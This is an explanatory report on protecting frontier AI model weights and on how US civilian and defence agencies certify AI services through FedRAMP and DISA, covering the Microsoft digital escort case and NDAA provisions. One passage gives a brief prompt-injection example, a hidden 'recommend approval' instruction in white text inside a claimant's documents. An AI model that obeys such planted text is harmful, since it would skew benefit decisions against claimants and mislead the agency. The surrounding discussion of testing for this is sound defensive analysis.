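- Develop a security standard for AI data centres in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against advanced states.
- Fund research on neglected defences, such as chips that leak fewer signals.
- Set up ways for AI companies and governments to share information about attacks and near misses.
- Identify important components that come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

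The information-sharing proposal responds partly to a breach at OpenAI in 2023. The company did not notify the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but an intelligence agency with information about other attacks would have been better able to judge.

NIST's SP 800-239 draft and ETSI's specification are early steps towards the standard that IAPS wants. Developing it in phases would let governments require the basic version in contracts or export permissions while companies worked on the harder parts.

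### Where AI companies say they stand

AI companies do not publish which RAND level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. The speaker adds that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops, which would fall short even of SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter commentary, puts frontier AI companies broadly at SL3, which is enough to stop criminal groups and insiders but not well-resourced states. Both sources are outside views, so they are weak evidence of how secure any particular company is.

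The commentary also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model. This is less serious than copying the model's weights, but it illustrates why RAND wants suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the AI company itself from SL3 upwards.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes a security goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. In February 2026, the company also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risks from AI. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the new version recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.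 But Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Zvi objects that a company should try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should be required to do. Anthropic's position is easier to understand if SL4 would slow it down while competitors carried on as before. Either way, customers and governments cannot treat the SL4 recommendation as a description of Anthropic's current security.

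Anthropic's *Previous goals*, its archive of completed and changed targets, shows that the company completed a goal on internal red-teaming on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. In red-teaming, staff or outsiders play the attacker to find weaknesses. This goal concerned people who misuse the models, so completing it reveals little about protection against theft.

Earlier plans at two competitors were also modest. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal, that Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo added that OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures even for models that significantly increased the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Either company may have strengthened its plans since.

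None of these plans amounts to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice at frontier companies falls short of SL5, and that unless the companies change course, they will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The task force exists to promote SL5, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but its view is consistent with the companies' public commitments.

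### Cost, delay and trust

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support. If a foreign state steals a model or hides a backdoor in it, the public may suffer much more than the company does. A company that pays for extra security on its own may also fall behind its competitors. Nevo therefore proposes government-owned facilities that companies would help run, starting with small pilot sites for using models before building a large site for training them.

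Strict security also slows research. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND says carefully designed interfaces would let more people work with a model without being able to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues also try to reduce the burden, by keeping most experiments outside the enclaves.

Nevo and the task force also argue that companies can prepare for SL5 without adopting it immediately. Thiergart and colleagues want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding it needs to. This sensibly addresses the worry about slowing research today, but it helps less with cost, because a company would have to build shielded rooms and order suitable chips before it knew whether it would use them. When it did switch, its work would still slow down, perhaps while it was racing a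 competitor that had not switched.

Training one model across several sites would be difficult under the draft, because the chips have to exchange updates during training and the draft forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves. Large transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. A courier who carried 100 terabytes once a day would move an average of about 9 gigabits per second, so the quantity of data might be manageable. The delay is a bigger problem, since chips in one city could not use updates from another until the next day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make such training infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be secure enough to justify relaxing it.

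Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that a company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and that privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict monitoring. As a partial remedy, they propose requiring two people for critical operations. This makes betrayal by one employee less dangerous, but an attacker with years to work and up to $1 billion might recruit two. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws.

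The building has a similar weakness, because under the draft the company's own security chief or site security manager would certify that a Red Zone meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A foreign government would have good reason to ask the same question before relying on the certificate.

Much of the support for these measures comes from a small group of people. Nevo co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, its later work on algorithms, and *AI Security Priorities*. Brass-Gershovich co-wrote the last two of these and the IAPS report. Their agreement should count for less than agreement among independent researchers, especially since the experts they interviewed disagreed so much about SL4 and SL5.

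### Why ordinary customers could not connect

Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 Network for developing, training and using models inside an AI company, with no connection to the internet. Most customers use AI models over the internet, so they could not reach a model on this network, whether they were in the United States or abroad.

A company could try a less isolated system with a strict limit on outgoing data. For SL4, RAND suggests that no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights should leave a protected site each year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 5.7 megabytes an hour. At six bytes per word, all the site's customers together would get about 950,000 words of plain text an hour, or roughly 3,000 answers of 300 words. This might be enough for a small government office but not for a popular chatbot. A higher limit would serve more people but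 would also let a thief copy the weights faster. Adding sites would also serve more people, but each site would hold another copy of the weights to protect.

RAND's preferred solution is a new kind of hardware security module. Organisations already use these tamper-resistant devices to protect encryption keys, which the device can use without revealing them. An AI version would hold the model's weights and process questions without releasing them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and it was unclear how the modules would share a large model or how a company would update it.

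Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* in 2026 still ranked developing a tamper-proof weight module eighth among the most important tasks in AI security, and confidential computing fourth. Even a perfect module would not stop a distillation attack. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations.

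Without such devices, a company with an SL5 network would have to either keep a model for its own use or put a copy somewhere less secure for customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect automated research to provide a growing share of a frontier model's value, so a company might decide to keep its best model inside that network. Customers could then have to wait for a weaker model, or until the company considered the original less sensitive.

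A foreign partner might be able to work in a Red Zone in its own country, since the SL5 Network can include distant offices. The draft leaves open how to vet non-US citizens and staff at international sites. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil, because those services can use the power of the state against a company based there.

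## How a US civilian agency approves a cloud or AI service

Two bodies have to approve an outside AI service before staff at a US civilian agency can use it for government work. FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, decides whether the service meets a common set of security requirements. The agency then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. Officials used to call both decisions "authorization", but FedRAMP now calls its own decision "certification" to avoid confusion with the agency's "authorization to operate" (ATO) (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

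Claude for Government is a useful example because Anthropic has published who holds the product's certification and who assessed it. The product went through Rev5, the older of FedRAMP's two routes, which is named after the fifth revision of NIST's SP 800-53. FedRAMP is replacing Rev5 with a faster route called 20x, which ChatGPT and several other AI services have used.

### The legal basis

Congress wrote the programme into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022, about a decade after the programme began. Under the Act, an agency must presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for its own decision, so it should not need to repeat the same tests. The agency can still add requirements if it has a demonstrable need, and it remains legally responsible for protecting its information. The Act expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. Representative James Walkinshaw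 of Virginia supports renewal, according to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, followed in July 2024 with memorandum M-24-15, which required FedRAMP to work faster and rely more on automation. In January 2026 FedRAMP promised that within the year it would complete the initial modernisation required by the Act and the memorandum.

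A company can sometimes win a federal contract before it has a certification. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clarified in July 2026 that its cloud vendors can do so, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026). The department must still authorise the service before putting its data on it.

### Drawing the boundary and choosing a baseline

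The provider first draws a system boundary around everything that handles the agency's data or could affect its security. For an AI assistant, this normally includes the web application, the storage for uploaded files, the servers that run the model, the logs and the administrators' accounts.

Anthropic keeps Claude for Government in a dedicated environment that is logically isolated from its commercial customers, according to its *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026). "Logically" means that software separates the two groups, so they can use the same buildings. The ordinary commercial service is outside the boundary.

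The provider takes a commercial risk when it draws the boundary. If the boundary is too wide, the provider spends money securing and documenting systems that agencies never use. If it leaves out something important, the assessor may make the provider start again, or, if nobody notices the omission, the agency's data is exposed.

The boundary also affects which features an agency gets. Anthropic warns that some new features need extra compliance review before they can enter the government version, and that others may never be added. According to an earlier Anthropic help page, Claude for Government did not yet include the company's coding tool. By the time the product became generally available on 30 September 2026, it could do coding and agentic work, in which the AI carries out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists only Chat mode for the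 web version, so the official ChatGPT may lack features that a civil servant uses at home.

Federal agencies grade their information by the harm a breach could do: Low for limited harm, Moderate for serious harm, and High for severe or catastrophic harm. The provider next chooses one of these levels as the baseline at which it wants to sell, and each agency must keep more sensitive data out of the service.

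FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines, published in 2023, have 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, counting enhancements. The MeriTalk commentary *The FedRAMP High Supply Crisis Is a Federal Security Problem* gives 325 for Moderate and 421 for High, but those were the totals under the previous revision of SP 800-53. The totals may change again, because FedRAMP consulted in March 2026 on updates to every family of controls.

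Claude for Government is one of relatively few services that meet the High baseline. The MeriTalk commentary counts about 80 High services on FedRAMP's public list in early 2025, of which only 48 had full authorisation, and argues that agencies sometimes put High data into Moderate services because they have no alternative. That data will have too little protection even if the provider has kept all its commitments.

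### Inheriting controls from another company

Few AI companies could meet 410 controls alone, and most don't need to. They can run their software on an already certified cloud and inherit its controls, just as a data centre tenant can inherit the operator's guards and locks.

Anthropic relies on Palantir, a data analytics company with a large government business, for Claude for Government's authorisation. Palantir holds the authorisation through a service called Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services. FedScoop's opinion article *A FedRAMP strategy for solving the cyber talent shortage* describes a similar arrangement, called a "landing zone", in which software companies place their applications inside a boundary that FedRAMP has already approved. It argues that this saves agencies a great deal of paperwork because one package of documents can cover many products.

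Inheritance divides the work among several parties. The company that runs the building controls who enters it. The AI company configures its own software and decides which of its staff can access customer data. The agency manages its users' accounts, and its suppliers cannot be expected to notice if it forgets to close the account of someone who has left.

It also makes the AI company dependent on its host. If Palantir lost its certification or ended the arrangement, Anthropic would presumably have to find another host or get a certification itself. An agency therefore needs to know which companies are involved. According to FedRAMP, the programme's public list (the Marketplace) has had a page for each service's outside resources since 2 November 2026, with FedRAMP-certified resources shown separately from uncertified ones.

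An agency can easily buy a product that lacks FedRAMP authorisation by mistake. Anthropic warns that Claude Enterprise, its commercial product for organisations, is not authorised even when an agency buys it through AWS's marketplace. Some of AWS's own cloud services are certified, but other products don't inherit those services' controls just because AWS sells them.

### Assessment and the agency's decision

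An independent assessor then checks the service against its baseline, as Schellman Compliance did for Claude for Government. The provider hires the assessor, and FedRAMP decides which firms it will recognise. An assessor that does poor work risks losing that recognition, but the agency and the people whose records it holds suffer most if the assessor misses a serious flaw.

Under Rev5, a provider has normally needed an agency willing to sponsor it. The sponsor studies the assessment and grants an initial authorisation before FedRAMP completes its own review. In FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, called this "a fairly large lift" for the first agency. Later agencies benefit from the sponsor's work, and the sponsor's officials are the first to answer for a bad decision.

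A senior agency official signs the ATO and accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. FedRAMP's certification does not transfer that risk to GSA. A-LIGN's *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, a guide from a company that assesses cloud providers, states that the ATO remains a risk decision for each agency.

A second agency can reuse the assessment but has to make its own decision about whether to use the service. Suppose a parks service wants an AI assistant to draft visitor leaflets, and a benefits office wants the same assistant to summarise medical evidence. Both can rely on the same tests of the provider's encryption, but the benefits office should check much more carefully who can see the conversations and how long the provider keeps them.

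It is hard to tell how often agencies reuse certifications. The official listings show one agency authorisation for ChatGPT and two for Google's Gemini for Government. These numbers probably understate use. FedRAMP wrote in November 2026 that services with pilot certifications had "already seen wide-scale usage across government", but admitted that it lacked the data to show this.

Politics can also override a certification. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which FedRAMP does not assess. Anthropic sued, with mixed results. By October GSA had agreed a new discount for government customers, and Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude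 to all levels* (2026) reported that use at federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year.

### Monitoring after approval

A cloud service changes constantly, so an assessment soon goes out of date. Under Rev5, providers scan for vulnerabilities every month, report what they have not yet fixed, and have an assessor retest part of the system each year. Agencies are supposed to read the results and withdraw their authorisation if the risk becomes too great.

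Since July 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace has been able to mark a service as certified but "in remediation" and to show whether the provider is under a corrective action plan. FedRAMP also sends test messages to providers' security inboxes to check that someone will read urgent warnings. FedRAMP says new rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities take effect on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

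Agencies do not always fully monitor the cloud services they use. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 12 recommendations on cloud security. It called on the State Department, the VA and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). The monitoring data a provider may send each month helps only if someone at the agency acts on it.

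### What FedRAMP 20x changed

A Rev5 package could be hundreds or thousands of pages long, most of them describing how the provider meets each control. Under 20x, which FedRAMP launched in March 2025, the provider supplies evidence for a set of "key security indicators", which are outcomes a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP wants providers to measure these outcomes automatically where they can.

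For example, a provider might document its administrator login policy in a Rev5 package with several paragraphs and screenshots. Under 20x, it could supply machine-readable evidence instead, such as a file, refreshed every day, that records what share of administrator accounts use a phishing-resistant login method. An agency's software could read the file and alert someone if the share fell. The daily updates also keep the evidence current, whereas a written document can go out of date.

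FedRAMP also publishes its own rules as structured data files. These files are the official version of its Consolidated Rules for 2026, and the web page that people read is only for reference.

The new method also lets providers largely define and justify their own security methods, according to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This suits a young company with an unusual design, but two services with the same certification may have reached it in quite different ways. An automatic measurement can also be precise but incomplete. For example, a count of protected administrator accounts misses any account that the provider forgot to include.

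Agencies have also had to learn the new method. As of May 2026, most had not reviewed a 20x package, and many were unsure what to do with one, according to FedTech.

20x also lets a provider apply directly to FedRAMP without a sponsor. According to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Director Details New Cybersecurity Service, 20x Expansion*, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, also wants FedRAMP to take over initial and ongoing certification from agencies. FedRAMP would then do much of the work, but the agency would still make the final decision and be blamed if it was wrong.

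### The four classes in late 2026

FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules, released in June 2026, replaced the three impact levels with four certification classes. FedRAMP (2026) describes how the new classes correspond to the old levels, and *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) gives the 20x numbers at the start of November.

| Class | What it replaces | Rev5 controls | 20x certifications |
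|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, an earlier preparatory status | None | 7 |
| B | Low | 156 | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | 323 | 14 from the pilot, 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | 410 | None |

Class A is for newcomers, who can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit of how a company's security controls worked over several months. Once a provider has a federal customer, it must start moving to a higher class within 12 months. A provider with only Class A can truthfully call its service FedRAMP certified, so a buyer should ask which class it holds.

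In early November FedRAMP counted 557 certified services. The programme had authorised fewer than 350 in its first ten years, so it has grown quickly. Of the 557, 37 were certified through 20x and the rest, more than nine in ten, through the older route. Nearly 100 more products had started the 20x process.

The older Rev5 route is closing. The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Crowell & Moring expect existing Rev5 certifications to end by the close of 2028. On 1 December 2026 FedRAMP published a notice on how it plans to close out the remaining ones.

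This matters particularly for High services such as Claude for Government, because 20x does not yet have a Class D for them to move to. In July FedRAMP planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. In October it was still consulting on the pilot's requirements. If Class D arrives late, High services will have less time to switch than less sensitive ones.

### The priority track for AI services

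In August 2025 GSA and FedRAMP decided to prioritise conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely, according to GSA (2025). To qualify, a provider had to offer a version of its service for large organisations, show that agencies wanted it, sell through GSA's main purchasing programme and be able to meet the 20x pilot requirements within two months. Qualifying providers received extra help before and after certification.

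In September 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the list. FedRAMP said that more than five large agencies had shown demand for it and that OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorisation by early November. The official listing dates ChatGPT's certification to 9 January 2026. This was presumably the Low authorisation, because FedRAMP didn't grant its first Moderate pilot authorisations until 6 March. If so, it took about four months. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November probably accounts for some of the delay.

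AI services with priority status were also eligible for the next stage, FedRAMP's Moderate pilot. FedRAMP says it otherwise limited the pilot to a few kinds of tool it considered critical and services that had passed the Low pilot. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorisation on 27 April.

A provider's track probably matters less now. FedRAMP opened 20x to every provider in August 2026, and the average final review had already fallen from a year to under 30 days by late 2025, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026).

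### Which AI assistants have certification

| Service | Level | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | High | Rev5, through Palantir | Certified |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | High | Inside the cloud company's certified service | Certified |
| Claude Enterprise | Moderate, if approved | 20x | In process |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Moderate (Class C) | 20x pilot | Certified |
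| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Moderate (Class C) | 20x, full rules | Certified |
| Gemini for Government | Low (Class B) | 20x pilot | Certified |

The two Moderate certifications differ slightly. ChatGPT has only the pilot version, while Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to satisfy the final Class C rules. The final rules require more assurance than the pilot did, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. FedRAMP began to show this difference publicly on 21 October 2026, so an agency that checked earlier could have missed it.

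The table also doesn't rank the companies by security, because a certification covers one product and the same model may be available at another level elsewhere. The Low certification in FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing covers only that package, and Google had already announced a High authorisation for Gemini in its Workspace office software in 2025. Microsoft likewise offers OpenAI's models at the High level through its government cloud. Will does not mention Microsoft's Copilot or xAI's Grok among the 20x services, but an assistant can be certified as part of a larger product.

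Agencies that build their own tools can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Vertex AI, two cloud services that give software developers access to AI models. These services do not necessarily lag far behind the commercial market. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) announced on 1 September that agencies could use the model in GovCloud, the company's separate cloud for US government work.

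### What the assessment leaves out

As Anthropic tells its customers, FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and an AI model is a software component that runs inside one.

Suppose the benefits office asks its assistant to summarise a claimant's medical evidence. The assessor will have checked who can open the file, whether the provider encrypts it and whether the system records each login. FedRAMP has no standard test of whether the summary is accurate or whether the model treats similar claimants alike. Certification also does not establish that the model would ignore an instruction hidden in the claimant's documents, such as "recommend approval" in white text. The benefits office has to test these things itself or find someone who can.

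The model can also change while the certification stays the same. Anthropic updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial models. A new model may behave very differently from the old one even if the servers, logins and encryption have not changed since the assessment. An agency should therefore test the assistant again when the model changes.

The assessment also mostly leaves out theft of a model's weights by a hostile state, because FedRAMP's requirements are meant to protect federal data and the weights belong to the company. Many of the controls help with both, since keeping intruders off the servers protects everything stored there. But even RAND's SL4 requires much more than FedRAMP's High baseline, and every 20x certification so far is at Moderate or below.

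A company that sells the same model to the public also keeps copies of the weights outside the government boundary, and FedRAMP's assessors do not examine the systems that hold those copies.

### Foreign providers and foreign customers

FedRAMP does not generally require providers to be American-owned, and foreign companies have obtained certifications. SAP, a German software company, sells certified services through its American subsidiary, SAP NS2. Anecdotes, a compliance software company based in Tel Aviv and Palo Alto, announced a 20x Class C certification in June 2026 (Anecdotes, 2026). Legora, a legal AI company founded in Stockholm, appeared among the marketplace's new listings in the autumn, though a company can be listed when it has only started the process.

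Other rules can still keep a foreign company out. Agencies may require a provider to store data in the United States or to employ only US citizens on certain work. Procurement laws exclude particular suppliers, such as China's Huawei. GSA's main purchasing programme also generally excludes products from countries without a suitable trade agreement, including China. Every assistant in the table above comes from an American company.

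Foreign governments are more immediately limited by what they can buy. Anthropic offers Claude for Government to US federal, state and local agencies and to "qualifying public sector organizations", and its sales page does not mention foreign governments. A ministry in Lisbon would ordinarily get the commercial version, which runs on different infrastructure. Before relying on the High certification, the ministry would need to ask Anthropic which of those 410 controls also apply to the commercial version.

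## Extra rules for defence and classified work

The US defence department, now also called the Department of War, starts with a service's FedRAMP assessment and adds its own requirements. FedRAMP's baselines don't cover classified information or "national security systems", which support intelligence, military command and similar work. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, decides which cloud services are secure enough for defence data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) contains most of the rules, including limits on where providers may keep the data and who may run the machines.

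### The four Impact Levels

The department grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. It uses four Impact Levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because it merged Levels 1 and 3 into the others.

| Impact Level | Data | FedRAMP starting point | Staff who may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and some unclassified data of low sensitivity | Moderate, with no extra controls | Any nationality |
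| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Moderate, plus defence controls | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | High, plus defence controls | As for Level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, plus defence controls and a set for classified systems | US citizens only |

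Controlled unclassified information is material that isn't secret but that law or policy requires the government to protect, such as some technical drawings of military equipment. An AI company that wants Level 5 would ordinarily still need FedRAMP's older Rev5 route, because the 20x route has no equivalent of High yet.

Like FedRAMP's controls, the defence controls come from NIST's SP 800-53. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) adds controls that FedRAMP leaves out and sets its own values for some of the parameters that SP 800-53 leaves open. It also expects the Defense Department to hold the encryption keys for its stored data, so that the department can make the data unreadable without the provider's help by destroying the keys. This protects an AI system's stored files better than its live conversations, because a model has to work on decrypted text.

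A provider may use defence data only as its contract allows, so an AI company presumably cannot train its models on soldiers' questions without permission. At Levels 4 and 5, the service must also keep working if the department cuts itself off from the internet during a conflict, so an AI assistant that normally relies on web searches would have to work without them.

### Location, separation and staff

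DISA requires defence data to stay under exclusive US legal jurisdiction so that foreign governments cannot seize it. This normally means the 50 states, Washington DC and US territories. An American base abroad may qualify, depending on the agreement with the host country, and the responsible US official can approve other places. Without such approval, a commercial data centre in Spain would not qualify, however strong its physical security.

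At Level 4, the provider may use software to separate defence data from other customers' data, but must show that it could hand another customer's data to the police without releasing the department's. Level 5 requires physical separation from everyone outside the federal government, including American state and city governments, though DISA was reviewing this section of its rules in January 2025. A Level 6 cloud needs its own infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work.

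Staff need background checks that become stricter as the level rises. At Level 5, an administrator who can access customer data needs a more thorough investigation than one who cannot. Even cleaners who enter the server rooms at Level 4 or above need a background check or an escort.

### How DISA grants a provisional authorisation

At Level 2, a FedRAMP Moderate or High approval is enough and DISA issues no separate document. From Level 4 upwards, a service needs a "provisional authorization". DISA describes a process with these main steps:

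1. A part of the defence department sponsors the service.
2. An independent assessor tests the defence controls, along with the FedRAMP ones if the service has no usable FedRAMP assessment.
3. DISA's own assessors check the results and write an overall judgement of the risk.
4. A senior DISA official decides whether to grant the authorisation.
5. An official responsible for the military customer accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorisation to operate for that particular use.

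The authorisation is provisional because the customer still has to make its own decision. It applies to one service, not to the whole company or the building. If the service runs on another company's cloud, it may lose its authorisation when that company loses its own. Providers must give six months' notice of a possible change of ownership so that military customers have time to remove their data.

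Defence buying officials must normally choose a provider that already has provisional authorisation from DISA, a stricter policy than the VA's. A newcomer at Level 6 cannot meet this requirement, because it needs a classified contract before its facility can get security clearance, and DISA cannot authorise the service until the facility has that clearance.

The military can't use every product on the department's list of cloud services, because some are approved only for testing. In 2025, DoD Cyber Exchange listed an authorised Level 4 service from DocuSign alongside products marked "Not Authorized for Operational Use".

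### Government regions and disconnected clouds

Cloud companies meet many of these rules by building separate regions for government work, such as AWS GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government. Level 6 clouds are more isolated, and users reach them through SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information, or through other approved private circuits. DISA expects a Level 6 cloud to be a close copy of the provider's commercial one, but only a company under contract to a federal department may provide it. Intelligence agencies have separate approved clouds for information above Secret.

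A disconnected cloud can't call a model over the internet. Someone has to bring in the weights, install them on chips inside the cloud and test the model, so users may wait longer for a new model than they would in GovCloud.

Some models for classified work also behave differently from the public versions. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and offered it only to customers working in classified environments. These models refuse less often when users give them classified material. Anthropic's access to this market may have changed since President Trump's order against the company in February 2026.

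### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the defence department's cloud systems. These included systems with Level 4 and 5 data, which foreign staff were not allowed to access. Microsoft worked around this rule by having "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, enter commands on the engineers' behalf.

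An engineer in China would ask to take on a repair, and an escort in the United States would pick up the request. The two met on a video call, the engineer sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the government system. Microsoft said its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". That may be literally true, but a harmful command from the engineer would do the same damage when the escort entered it.

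Many escorts couldn't judge what they were entering. One contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were preferred. An escort there told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, conceded that an escort would not recognise a malicious program with an innocent name.

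Erickson thought the damage an engineer could do was limited, and Microsoft pointed to its training and internal reviews. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the system, said that activity logs and other safeguards left little risk. ProPublica reported no confirmed attack by this route, though escorts who didn't understand the commands would probably not have noticed one.

Cost helps explain why Microsoft chose this arrangement. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for the company, told ProPublica that defence officials had suggested hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly. Microsoft thought this would make the service too expensive. NIST guidance already allowed foreigners to do maintenance work under escort, but the escorts were supposed to be technically qualified.

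The arrangement passed review partly because Microsoft described it vaguely. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company gave the department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft said that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel". It did not mention that these people included foreigners working abroad, or that a staffing company might employ the escorts.

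Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessor it hired, but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos strongly denied. DISA accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the Defense Department, blamed the failure to ask Microsoft exactly the right question. But a reviewer who read that passage could have asked who the unscreened people were.

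### What the department changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for defence cloud systems in July 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, according to ProPublica.

The department's new rules that September were less strict. ProPublica reported that people from "non-adversarial countries" could still work on defence clouds, but their escorts now had to understand the technology. Providers must also keep logs that identify the worker and the escort, their countries of origin and the commands they ran. Requiring technical knowledge from escorts addresses the skills gap, but the logs still have to be read. ProPublica also reported that the department had said in August that it might accept escorted foreigners for infrastructure support if they had view-only access.

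Congress put a ban on access from adversarial countries into law in December 2025. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as a ban on citizens of those countries, while the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* refers to individuals "in" them. A Chinese citizen working for a cloud company in Seattle would be covered by the first description but not the second. An earlier proposal, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), targeted everyone who was not a citizen of the United States or an allied country.

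### AI security in the defence authorisation acts

The ban was part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The act also deals with the theft of AI models, which FedRAMP mostly leaves out. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the department to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI it acquires. The framework must cover model weights, source code, training data and details of the algorithms.

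Section 1513 applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host these systems. Its strictest requirements should protect the most capable AI systems to a level similar to that of national security systems. The department must build on NIST's existing publications and weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development. But contractors will have no new duties under section 1513 until the department writes the framework and adds it to its contract rules. Congress set no deadline for either step, but it required a progress report within 180 days.

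Section 1512 requires a security policy for the department's own use of AI, covering threats such as poisoned training data, unauthorised access and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The deadlines were 180 days after the act for the policy and 31 August 2026 for a report to Congress, according to a summary of U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

Section 1532 bans the department from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and names the Chinese company DeepSeek. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use these tools either. The defence secretary can make exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Since the ban depends on where the AI comes from, a DeepSeek model would presumably be banned even on an authorised American cloud.

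Other sections of the act give instructions to officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the National Security Agency must write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. A section on the use of publicly available models in classified environments also calls for policies on testing AI. A new defence department team must develop a common way to assess models, including their security.

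A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next act, for fiscal year 2027, would add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying new models quickly. Congress had not passed the act by mid-November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

### What foreign customers can buy

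A foreign customer can usually buy a Level 2 service, because the provider may sell it to anyone. Level 4 is mainly for American federal, state, local and tribal governments and the companies that support them, though DISA sometimes authorises a service with other commercial customers. Levels 5 and 6 are for federal bodies and their contractors. DISA does not list foreign governments, even close allies, as customers for Levels 4, 5 or 6.

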